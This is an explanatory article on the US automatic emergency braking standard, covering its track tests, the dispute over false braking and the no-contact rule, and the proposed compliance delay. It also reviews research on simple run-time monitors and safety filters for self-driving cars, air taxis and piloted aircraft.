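*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires AEB to work between 10 and 145 km/h (90 mph) when the obstacle is a vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian. In the track tests, the car must warn the driver, brake by itself and avoid touching the obstacle.

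| Obstacle | Test speed of the car (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10 to 80, or 70 to 100 if the tester also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80, or 70 to 100 if the tester also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80, with or without the tester braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10 to 60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10 to 60 | Day |
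| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10 to 55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10 to 65 | Day and dark |

When the tester brakes, they press the pedal hard enough to slow the vehicle at 0.4 g (3.9 metres per second squared), and AEB has to supply the rest of the braking. The dark tests take place in almost no ambient light, once with dipped headlamps and once with full beam.

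A vehicle fails the test if it makes contact even once. Several carmakers and suppliers asked for a pass mark of five runs out of seven, which NHTSA used in its consumer safety ratings. The agency refused because it considers automatic emergency braking mature enough to succeed every time in ideal conditions.

The standard also bars carmakers from offering a control that turns AEB off, except in police vehicles. AEB may still shut down when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive for off-road use. Some owners now deal with false braking by turning AEB off, which they could not do in a car built to this standard.

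### The steel plate and the gap between parked cars

The trench plate, a known cause of false radar detections, is 3.7 m long, 2.4 m wide and 25 mm thick. The tester fixes it flat on the track with its long side along the direction of travel and drives straight at it in daylight at 80 km/h. The run begins 111 m from the plate, which is 5 seconds away at that speed, and ends when the car crosses the plate's leading edge or stops short of it.

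In some runs, the tester doesn't touch the brake. In others, the tester releases the accelerator no later than 2.1 seconds (47 m) before the plate and brakes 1.1 seconds (24 m) before it. The runs with braking matter because AEB also strengthens a driver's own braking, so a false detection could turn gentle braking into hard braking.

In the pass-through test, two dummy cars stand side by side with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels, and the test car drives between them at 80 km/h. A car 1.8 m wide has about 1.35 m to spare on each side. The test checks whether the system can distinguish cars beside its path from cars in it. At 47 m, a radar misaligned by 0.8 degrees, the limit in Volkswagen's service bulletin, shifts a parked car's apparent position sideways by about 0.65 m, which leaves it outside the path. An error of 1.7 degrees would make the parked car appear to be in the path.

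In both tests, the car fails if AEB adds a peak deceleration of 0.25 g or more to what the tester's own braking produces. That is about 2.5 metres per second squared, or half of what UN Regulation 152 requires in a real emergency. A system that mistakes the plate for a stopped car and brakes fully will fail. Daimler called such a plate unrepresentative when NHTSA tested a truck on one, but the car standard uses one anyway.

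The limit applies only to peak deceleration, so a car can pass despite long, mild false braking. Suppose a car starts braking at 0.24 g when it is 2 seconds from the plate. It reaches the plate a little over two seconds later, having slowed from 80 to 61 km/h, a loss of 12 mph. That loss is within the range that Tesla drivers reported, and a driver behind who reacted after 1.5 seconds would end up 8 m closer.

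### What the track leaves out

The test conditions make the results repeatable, but they also exclude most of the suspected causes of false braking. The track is dry, straight and almost level, with no dips. The tester does not drive towards a low sun or in rain or fog, and the sensors are clean. Apart from the dummy cars, nothing may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path, and the car may not pass beneath a bridge, overhead sign or gantry.

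A car could brake falsely at every bridge, shadow and hilltop mentioned in the Freightliner and Tesla complaints and still pass both tests.

NHTSA wrote that the tests "establish only a baseline" and cannot eliminate false activations. To limit them, it relies on its power to treat excessive false braking as a safety defect and on carmakers' interest in avoiding complaints, an incentive it said had worked for earlier technologies. That was optimistic, since the agency had upgraded its largest investigation of false braking, into Honda's CR-V and Accord, a month before the standard came out.

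### Would a no-contact rule cause more false stops?

Carmakers argue that it would, because a car that must never touch the obstacle has to commit to braking earlier. For a stationary obstacle, the latest moment to brake, measured as time to collision, is

t = v / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 9 metres per second squared, the car must start braking 0.6 seconds before impact at 40 km/h, 1.2 seconds before at 80 km/h and 1.5 seconds before at 100 km/h. Brakes that take time to build up pressure add a few tenths. At 100 km/h the software therefore has to decide when the obstacle is still more than 40 m away and the evidence is weaker.

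The driver also has more options at that distance. Moving 2 m sideways at a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds at any speed. Above roughly 58 km/h, a driver can still steer round an obstacle when it is too late to stop. At 100 km/h, AEB must therefore already be braking for about 0.6 seconds while an alert driver might still steer clear. Some of the extra braking would be nuisance activation rather than false detection, but drivers will dislike both.

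NHTSA replied that last-minute steering works only if an adjacent lane is free and the driver has the skill to steer into it at speed. It also noted that the standard does not specify what AEB must do when the driver steers. A carmaker can therefore let steering cancel the braking.

Honda gave NHTSA the example of a car parked on the right where the road curves left. NHTSA answered that software can work out the shape of the road, and that the evidence improves as the moving car gets closer. Both points are true, but a no-contact rule limits how long the software can wait for better evidence.

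The carmakers' trade association proposed a compromise for pedestrians. It would ban contact at speeds up to 30 km/h and, above that, allow an impact at up to 25 km/h, which it said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%. The compromise would give the software little extra time. A car travelling at 60 km/h has to start braking 0.93 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian to avoid hitting them, or 0.77 seconds before to hit them at 25 km/h. The difference is 0.16 seconds, enough for one or two more sensor readings at ten a second.

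The larger benefit to carmakers is that a bad run would not necessarily mean failure. If a system's detection time varies by 0.2 seconds between runs and a single contact fails the car, the carmaker has to set the trigger early enough for the slowest run, so the car will brake earlier than necessary on all the others. Fiat Chrysler's successor company raised this concern. NHTSA thought that the variation came from testing cars not designed to meet the standard, and would shrink once carmakers had a target. It rejected the compromise, writing that hitting a person "is not acceptable at any speed".

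Both sides could point to test results, which showed that cars could meet the pedestrian requirements but most did not. NHTSA had tested six 2023 models from different makers, and at least one met them all. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, told the agency that 33 of 194 systems from that model year avoided the pedestrian dummy in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 did so at night.

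None of these tests measured whether the cars that passed also braked falsely more often on the road, which the two sides dispute. A carmaker could reach the no-contact standard with better sensors, which would reduce both missed obstacles and false stops, or by lowering the trigger threshold of its existing sensors, which would produce more false stops. Either approach would meet the standard if the car also passed the plate and parked-car tests.

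### How much AEB prevents

The evidence that AEB prevents crashes is strong for cars hitting cars and weaker for pedestrians. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported in January 2025 that AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It found that AEB cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

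These comparisons count actual crashes, so they include any in which an AEB-equipped car hit something after a false stop. But when an AEB-equipped car brakes falsely and is hit from behind, the standard comparison does not count the crash against AEB, because the car with AEB was the one struck.

In 2024 the motoring organisation AAA tested automatic braking in new cars and in older versions of the same models. At speeds up to 35 mph, the new cars avoided every collision with a stationary target, while the older ones avoided about half. Most of the new cars still stopped in time at 45 mph, but none did at 55 mph (89 km/h), which is slightly above the highest speed at which Standard 127 requires a car to stop without help from the driver.

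Nearly all new US cars have some form of AEB, but this does not mean the cars are close to meeting the standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have kept a 2016 promise to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles. A system can count toward that promise by slowing a car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, though IIHS notes that many current systems do far better.

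### The lawsuit, the freeze and the proposed delay

The carmakers first asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA responded that November with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which has the same title as the original rule. NHTSA clarified some of the wording but kept the no-contact requirement. On 17 January 2025 the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

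Three days later a new administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) temporarily delayed the November amendment. The freeze did not change the 2029 deadline. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court put the case on hold at the government's request in late February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026. The amended wording has since entered the federal code.

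On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until 2032. In its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, administrator Jonathan Morrison says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after official publication. As of early December 2026, the deadline in force is still 2029.

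Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argues that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some AEB. The second argument is weak because the 2016 promise required so little. Still, if the estimate of 362 lives saved holds for each model year, two more years without the standard would lead to up to about 720 more deaths over those cars' time on the road, and fewer if many models meet it early.

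The proposal may also help settle the dispute, because NHTSA asks for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The 2021 law still requires an AEB standard for cars, so the agency can change the standard more easily than drop it.

Heavy trucks have no AEB standard. NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator proposed one in 2023 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The agencies estimated that it would prevent 19,118 crashes and save 155 lives a year, according to Truckinginfo's *Proposed Rule Would Require Automatic Emergency Braking, Stability Control*. Under the proposal, according to NHTSA, drivers would have had to keep AEB on, so fleets whose trucks braked falsely could not have switched it off. Safety and Health Magazine's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reported that in July 2026 the government was planning a revised proposal instead of a final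 rule.

### Why track tests cannot show that false stops are rare

Suppose a car brakes falsely at an average rate of r per mile, and the events are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

To show that false stops occur less than once per 100,000 miles, a test fleet must drive about 300,000 miles without one. If one occurs, the fleet must drive about 474,000 miles in total.

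| Rate to rule out | Miles with no false stop | Cars driving 12,000 miles each for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 250 |
| 1 in 10 million miles | 30 million | 2,500 |

A carmaker can easily drive the miles in the top row, but one false stop per 100,000 miles adds up across a whole country. Americans drive cars and light trucks about 3 trillion miles a year, so if the standard led to one extra false stop per 100,000 miles, there would be 30 million more a year. If one in 1,000 injured somebody, the 30,000 injuries would outnumber those the standard is meant to avoid or lessen. The Tesla reports suggest a much lower risk for mild events, but full stops are more dangerous, and nobody knows how many of the 30 million would be full stops.

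Each run at the steel plate covers 111 m, so covering 300,000 miles would take more than 4 million runs. But a run at a plate is much more demanding than 111 m of ordinary road, so comparing distances understates what track tests can show. Thirty runs without false braking, which take a day or two, would show with 95% confidence that the car brakes falsely at fewer than one plate in ten. If drivers meet such a plate once every 10,000 miles, that means less than one false activation at a plate per 100,000 miles of driving.

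The track tests provide no information about bridges, and they can only cover causes that somebody has already thought of. Even for plates, a few runs prove little, because a car that brakes falsely at one plate in five has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row.

Field data would cover false braking from causes nobody has thought of. Cars would have to record every automatic braking event, with a few seconds of video, the location, the speed lost and the software version, along with total miles driven. Reviewers could then sort the events into justified, unneeded and false. Carmakers could also run new software in customers' cars without letting it control the brakes and record where it would have braked, much as the NASA study ran its ground-avoidance software on recorded Cessna flights. The same recordings would show whether cars that pass the no-contact tests brake falsely more often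 than cars that fail them.

NHTSA considered requiring cars to store such data as an alternative to the two track tests. It also considered asking carmakers to document that they had followed a recognised safety process, but included neither in the standard it adopted.

### How UN Regulation 152 differs

Several commenters urged NHTSA to adopt UN Regulation 152 instead. NHTSA declined because the rule permits some contact and was written years earlier under an agreement that the United States has not joined.

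The UN rule is less strict than the US standard about missed obstacles but covers false detections more broadly. It sets a general duty to avoid automatic braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision, and it lists scenarios in which the carmaker must show how the system behaves. Besides the car parked beyond a bend, these include turning at a junction in front of a stopped oncoming car, following a car that turns off, and changing lanes at roadworks. Under the UN rule, carmakers therefore already have to address the case Honda raised in its objection to the US standard.

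Part of the difference is legal. Under the UN system, an authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale, so it can examine documents and use judgement. US carmakers certify their own cars, and the law requires federal standards to be "stated in objective terms". A 0.25 g limit on peak braking over a plate of fixed size meets that requirement, but a duty to avoid unneeded braking would be hard to enforce.

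Regulation 152 also gives the driver a right to interrupt the braking, which Standard 127 does not mention. Carmakers may provide an override, but the US tests do not cover it, because the tester always releases the accelerator when the warning sounds.

The broader duty does not come with a measured result either, because neither rule sets a maximum rate of false stops.

### Sorting scenarios with ISO 21448

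ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), describes the kind of safety process that NHTSA considered. Engineers following it sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. They aim to make the hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, rare enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a car's radar and camera both falsely detect an obstacle at a bridge, the radar because of the overhead steel and the camera because of the shadow under the bridge. This happens only in late-afternoon sun, and the car brakes fully from 30 metres per second (67 mph). As long as nobody at the company has heard of this, the scenario is unknown and hazardous, and no track test will include it.

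Then a customer sends in a video, and the scenario becomes known. The engineers look for what the standard calls the triggering condition, here overhead steel combined with a hard-edged shadow, and for the design weakness it exposes. They also judge how bad the result could be. If the car braked to a full stop, a driver one second behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds would need a longer gap to stop in time.

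The engineers decide that when the target might be a bridge, the car will brake at only 3 metres per second squared for one second, then release the brakes unless the camera detects a clear outline of a vehicle. The gap to the following car now shrinks by 4.5 m. After tests at that bridge and others, in different light, the company may reclassify the scenario as known and not hazardous.

The change can create a new hazard. Suppose a real truck has stopped in the shadow under the bridge, and the camera cannot make out its outline. Full braking from 60 m away would stop the car in 50 m, but with gentle braking all the way, the car would hit the truck at about 52 mph. So the engineers have to check for missed obstacles every time they remove a false stop, and the standard calls for reassessing the system after each change.

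Field data can suggest how many unknown scenarios remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next event will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 40 false stops, and 12 of them had causes that occurred only once, about 30% of future false stops will come from causes the engineers have not yet seen. If that share stays high as the fleet drives more miles, the company has not driven enough, or not in enough different places.

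ISO 21448 does not specify how many false stops are acceptable. The carmaker chooses and justifies the limit, and keeps the analysis, which outsiders seldom see. Even NHTSA had to ask Daimler for any such analysis it had done.

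## Research designs for a last-resort brake and their measured errors

Manufacturers seldom publish how often their obstacle-avoidance systems err. University researchers have published some error counts, mostly from simulation, for emergency brakes they designed. Much like the F-16's ground-avoidance system, these designs use a simple program that monitors a complex one, or a human, and takes over only when it predicts a collision.

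### A simple monitor for a complex system

Self-driving cars detect obstacles largely with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can test a network on every possible scene, so nobody can prove that it will detect every parked truck. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described his Simplex architecture, a way to use software that engineers cannot fully check. The complex software runs the machine while a much simpler program monitors it. The simple program takes control when the machine nears a state from which that program could no longer keep it safe, so engineers have to prove only that the simple program works.

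The general approach is called run-time assurance, because the checking happens while the system runs. It can also be used to monitor a person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes aircraft collision-avoidance systems as supervisors of this kind, which do not intervene until safety is at risk.

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies run-time assurance to aircraft. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) summarises it as a monitor that switches a single drone to a safe controller, which makes the drone loiter or ends the flight. The paper criticises the standard for providing no way to tell other drones in a swarm why the switch happened. The programmer whose DJI drone stopped without sending his app any signal had a similar problem.

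Run-time assurance doesn't remove the trade-off between false stops and missed obstacles, because the monitor can make either error.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Sha's idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. The team had reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In all four, the software had missed or disregarded something in the car's path.

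Their monitor needs only the distance to an obstacle and the stretch of road it blocks. It does not classify obstacles, so it can't lose track of changing classifications as Uber's software did.

The monitor uses a spinning lidar with a vertical stack of beams, each at a fixed angle. On a flat road the beams reach the ground at increasing distances, and a line drawn from each point to the next is level. If two neighbouring beams hit the back of a parked car, both points are at the same distance and the line between them is vertical. The software marks a point as an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

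Because the method is plain geometry, the researchers could work out what it is certain to detect. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to be sure of catching enough of them. The guarantee has the form

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. Once a rule-maker decides how low an obstacle the car must detect, the formula gives the distance D at which detection is certain, less a small margin. The highest speed from which the car can always stop in time is then

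v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is now the braking deceleration and L the computing delay. For obstacles at least 0.75 m high, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the paper gives 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h.

Working backwards gives a D of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. Its 32 beams were about 1.3 degrees apart on average, which leaves gaps of about half a metre between them at 21 m. A lidar with more beams would raise the guaranteed speed.

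The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle, and in a third of them they deleted that vehicle from the main software's detections. Below 64 km/h, the monitored car did as well as one that braked fully from the start, so it collided only when the collision was unavoidable.

The researchers also ran the detection method on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic check found 163 that the method seemed to have missed. They inspected each one and blamed inaccurate labels for 153. In the other 10, the method had split one vehicle into two pieces, which left no missed obstacles.

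This result is good, but the sample is small. The same vehicle in successive frames counts as several obstacles, and Waymo's scenes last 20 seconds each, so the test covers about five minutes of driving. The people who judged the disputed cases had also designed the system.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the car will stop for a real obstacle, but it does not rule out stops when there is no obstacle, so even a car that never moved would satisfy it.

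The paper's definition of a correct detection is also more lenient toward errors that cause false stops. Placing an obstacle too far away counts as an error if the estimate is off by more than 10 cm plus 5% of the distance. Placing it too close is always acceptable, because that cannot directly cause a collision. The paper gives no count of false overrides, but it describes one comparison, starting at 1 metre per second with an obstacle in the next lane, in which brief false detections hardly affected the car's speed. In the faster simulations, false detections sometimes prevented a crash by making the car brake early.

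The proof also assumes that every beam that hits something solid sends back a measurable reflection. Rain, fog, dust, smoke and very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces can all break that assumption. The paper estimates that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would reach only 10 m, and the guaranteed speed would fall to about 44 km/h. In dense fog it would reach 1 m, but its lowest beam meets the road 3.9 m ahead, so the method could not detect the ground. Rain can also cause a false early reflection, which the monitor would treat as a nearby obstacle.

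Other assumptions are about the car. The worst computing delays in the researchers' own measurements add up to 0.048 seconds, almost five times the figure in the formula. Correcting this lowers the guaranteed speed only slightly, to 63 km/h. Brakes that take 0.3 seconds to engage would lower it to 55 km/h. The theorem covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it would not have covered the pedestrian walking across the road in Tempe.

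The proof is still useful because its conditions are written down, so an engineer can check whether they hold on a given road and day, which is impossible with a neural network. But someone has to check them, and a car that could not detect that haze had shortened its lidar's range would keep driving at 64 km/h.

### Braking for the next lane

Some of the same researchers later measured unneeded braking. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the lane beside a simulated car, close to the car's own lane but where it posed no danger. The car finished its route in all 10 runs without a monitor but in only one with Perception Simplex, because the monitor had no lane information and brought the car to a full stop.

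As a remedy, they gave the monitor the lane markings that the neural network had detected. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. With this change, the car finished 7 of 10 runs. In both versions, it stopped every time for an obstacle in its own lane.

Safety standards normally forbid a checkable monitor from relying on a neural network. The researchers argue that lane detection is an exception, because a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway. They prove that the guarantee holds if the lane detection works and does not depend on the obstacle detection the monitor is checking. If both fail at once, the new design is riskier than the old one. Assuming each fault has a 50% chance of causing harm and a 50% chance of misleading any monitor that relies on it, the chance of harm is 75% without a monitor,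 50% with the original design and 62.5% with the new one.

In the experiment, one network detected both lanes and obstacles, using the same sensors. Low sun could disturb both types of detection, so their failures may be less independent than the proof requires. The simulations included no sensor faults, other traffic or bad weather.

A separate test used a different method to avoid full stops. When the main software missed an obstacle, the monitor alerted it so that it could plan a way round. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

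### An air taxi that stops and hovers

Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, adapted the monitor to a pilotless air taxi descending onto a landing pad. A lidar under the aircraft scans the space below, and the override stops the descent and holds the aircraft in a hover.

The safe descent speed depends on how quickly the aircraft can slow down. Assuming a 6 m/s wind, a full load and two failed engines, the researchers estimated its deceleration at 1.34 m/s². They replaced that fixed figure with a running estimate from the flight controls, which averaged 4.25 m/s² in the simulation. Safe speed rises roughly with the square root of deceleration, so the aircraft could descend about 1.8 times as fast. Landing from 100 m took 34.2% less time, and no run ended in a collision.

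The researchers acknowledge that the faster descent carries a risk. If an engine failed on the way down and the available deceleration dropped from 4.25 to 1.34, the stopping distance would more than triple, and the guarantee would not hold until the aircraft had slowed.

The simulation included no main flight software, so every obstacle the monitor detected counted as one that the main software had missed. The simulation therefore cannot show how often the monitor would interrupt a landing that was going well. If a false obstacle persisted below the aircraft, the aircraft would hover with passengers on board until a remote operator took over. The Matrice 4 drone would similarly hover over a false obstacle on its way home.

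### The corridor monitor

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, which researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich published in November 2026, reports counts of missed collisions and false braking for a monitor that can apply a car's brakes. The monitor runs on cheap hardware with one lidar mounted low at the front of the car, and the main driving system sends it the planned path.

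The monitor uses that path to compute the corridor that the car's body will sweep, including the extra width on bends, and ignores everything outside it. The researchers tested this corridor in simulation at speeds up to 30 km/h, with a cylinder at its outer edge. A simpler four-sided zone always detected the cylinder, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of runs. A strip traced by the car's two rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.7% of runs. The full corridor always detected it in time to prevent a collision. The cylinder was always in the car's way, so this test could not measure false stops.

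Inside the corridor, any of three rules can trigger the brakes. The lidar scans ten times a second.

| Rule | What must be true | Consecutive scans |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The object is within emergency stopping distance, and its speed is not yet known reliably | 2, or 1 if it is very close and blocks much of the corridor |
| Last chance | The object will still be in the corridor when the car arrives, and the car must brake now | 3 |
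| Combined score | Partial evidence from position and urgency adds up to at least 0.89 | 2 |

The combined score is 1 − (1 − P)(1 − U), where P and U are the ratings for position and urgency, each from 0 to 1. The car brakes if both ratings are 0.7, which gives a score of 0.91, but not if one drops to 0.6, which lowers the score to 0.88.

Waiting for three scans takes 0.2 seconds, much less than Uber's one-second delay. A car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 m in 0.2 seconds.

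The researchers tested the rules in two sets of 200,000 simulated encounters, adding random errors to the measurements. In one set, a vehicle ahead brakes. In the other, a pedestrian-sized object crosses the car's path and becomes visible only when it enters the corridor. The researchers excluded collisions that even the earliest possible braking could not have prevented.

| Outcome | Vehicle ahead brakes | Pedestrian crosses |
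|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable collisions | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable collisions with no brake command | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Harmless encounters | 18 | 71,497 |
| Harmless encounters with a false brake command | 4 (22%) | 799 (1.12%) |

In all 75 misses behind a braking vehicle, the car was slowly approaching a vehicle that had already stopped, and the urgency score stayed too low until contact. The 22% false-braking rate is very uncertain because it comes from 4 of only 18 harmless encounters, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 48%. There were so few harmless encounters because the vehicle ahead always braked, so a car that held its speed almost always hit it.

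### Why the monitor misses a quarter of crossings

The position rule stops applying after three scans, once the monitor has a reliable estimate of the object's speed. If the pedestrian enters the corridor beyond the emergency stopping distance, the position rule does not fire in time and the other two rules must trigger the brake. A person 0.4 m wide scores as urgent only when the gap is small.

The researchers accept these misses because a false emergency stop interrupts a normal journey. They set the scan counts and the 0.89 threshold to keep such stops rare. They expect the main driving system, which has better sensors on the roof, to handle pedestrians who stay visible for several scans. They reserve the monitor for sudden intrusions.

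That is reasonable for a backup, but the crossing simulations were meant to represent those sudden intrusions, so 24.2% is the miss rate in the situation the monitor is designed for. A real main system might notice many of these pedestrians before they reached the corridor, but the simulations did not include a main system.

The figure may also be too favourable, since it counts brake commands and not prevented collisions. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before impact and 0.048 seconds before it would be too late to brake. The simulated brakes did nothing for the first 0.2 seconds, so in some of the 26,276 encounters that count as successes, the car probably still hit the pedestrian, though more slowly. The monitor gave a command in only about 12,400 of the 93,840 unavoidable collisions, so in most of them it did nothing to soften the impact.

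### Trials are not miles

A false-braking rate of 1.12% means one false stop in about 89 harmless crossings. In the simulation, the pedestrian reached the middle of the corridor within 3 seconds of the car. Converting the rate to false stops per mile or per day requires knowing how often such crossings happen. A campus shuttle that meets 20 such pedestrians a day would stop falsely once every four or five days. A car on rural roads that meets one a month would stop falsely about once in seven years.

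Even those estimates depend on real pedestrians behaving like the simulated ones, which crossed at constant speed. Someone who walks briskly up to the kerb and stops might trigger more false braking. Every encounter involved a real object, so the 799 false commands were reactions to people who would have got out of the way. The test did not cover raindrops, exhaust fumes or other false obstacles.

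The base-rate problem is worse for a last-resort brake than for an ordinary one, because its monitor is needed only when the main system has failed. If the main system alone would let one close crossing in 100,000 end in an avoidable collision, the monitor would brake falsely about 1,120 times for each time it was needed. Improving the main system increases the share of the monitor's interventions that are false, unless the main system also keeps the car further from pedestrians.

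The paper reports that no intervention caused a collision, but each simulation contained only the car and one object, so nothing could hit the car from behind. If a car brakes to a stop from 30 km/h and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by 12.5 m. A driver following one second behind starts with a gap of only 8.3 m.

### Filters that correct a pilot's commands

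The monitors for cars and air taxis can respond to an emergency only with full braking or a hover. A safety filter instead changes an unsafe command as little as possible. If a pilot flies a drone diagonally towards a wall, the filter can reduce the speed towards the wall and leave the sideways motion unchanged. The pilot keeps some control, and a false detection should do less harm.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports that in simulation, faster flight needed more frequent and more forceful interventions, and that a drone with too little acceleration sometimes had no safe command left. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second that can slow at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it detects a wide wall 8 metres ahead, it cannot stop in time, and a small correction will not steer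 it clear.

Singletary and colleagues tested a related method on a modified F-16 with a human pilot. Their software continuously mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h measures the safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β is a constant the designers choose. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the control when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h is 0. In September 2024 the pilots tried to fly through height limits and a virtual fence. The aircraft stayed within them in all 14 tests, though it briefly exceeded its g limits by a fraction of a g.

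The system began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the minimum height. When the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed up and down because control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they put the pilot's authority first. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does nothing until the last moment and then takes over almost completely.

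An earlier version stopped a piloted quadrotor from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence. In all these flights the limits were preset positions and values, so false obstacle detections could not occur.

Other researchers are changing how the pilot and the filter communicate. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) proposes treating a drone operator's commands as requests that software checks before carrying them out. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), the operator of a small DJI Tello drone feels the intervention as a force on the hand controller, adjusted to the operator's preference. With such a force, a pilot could feel immediately that the system is resisting, which the pilots of falsely stopped drones often had to guess. But a motion-capture system in the room supplied the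 positions of the drone and the obstacles, so the experiment did not include on-board sensor errors.

Most evidence about people's reactions comes from other machines. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared a filter that takes account of the driver's input, one that intervenes only at the last moment, and no filter in a racing-simulator study with 83 participants. It did not test how drivers respond to a false intervention. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people steering a legged robot had less work to do with shared control, but the gain in safety was not statistically significant. One trial used ropes that the robot's lidar could not detect, so the human had to compensate for missed obstacles.

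Many developers may never have had to study false overrides of a human. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey of developers on what their systems do when a monitor finds a violation. Of 34 respondents, 30% said the system notifies the operator, 20% said it hands over control, and only 3% said it takes control away.

Studies of piloted drones have so far concentrated on whether the filter keeps the aircraft safe and how an intervention feels. Researchers could measure the effect of false detections by inserting false obstacles at random moments during ordinary flights, without warning the pilots. They could record how long each pilot takes to recognise the error, what the pilot tries first, and how many false stops occur before the pilot switches the system off.
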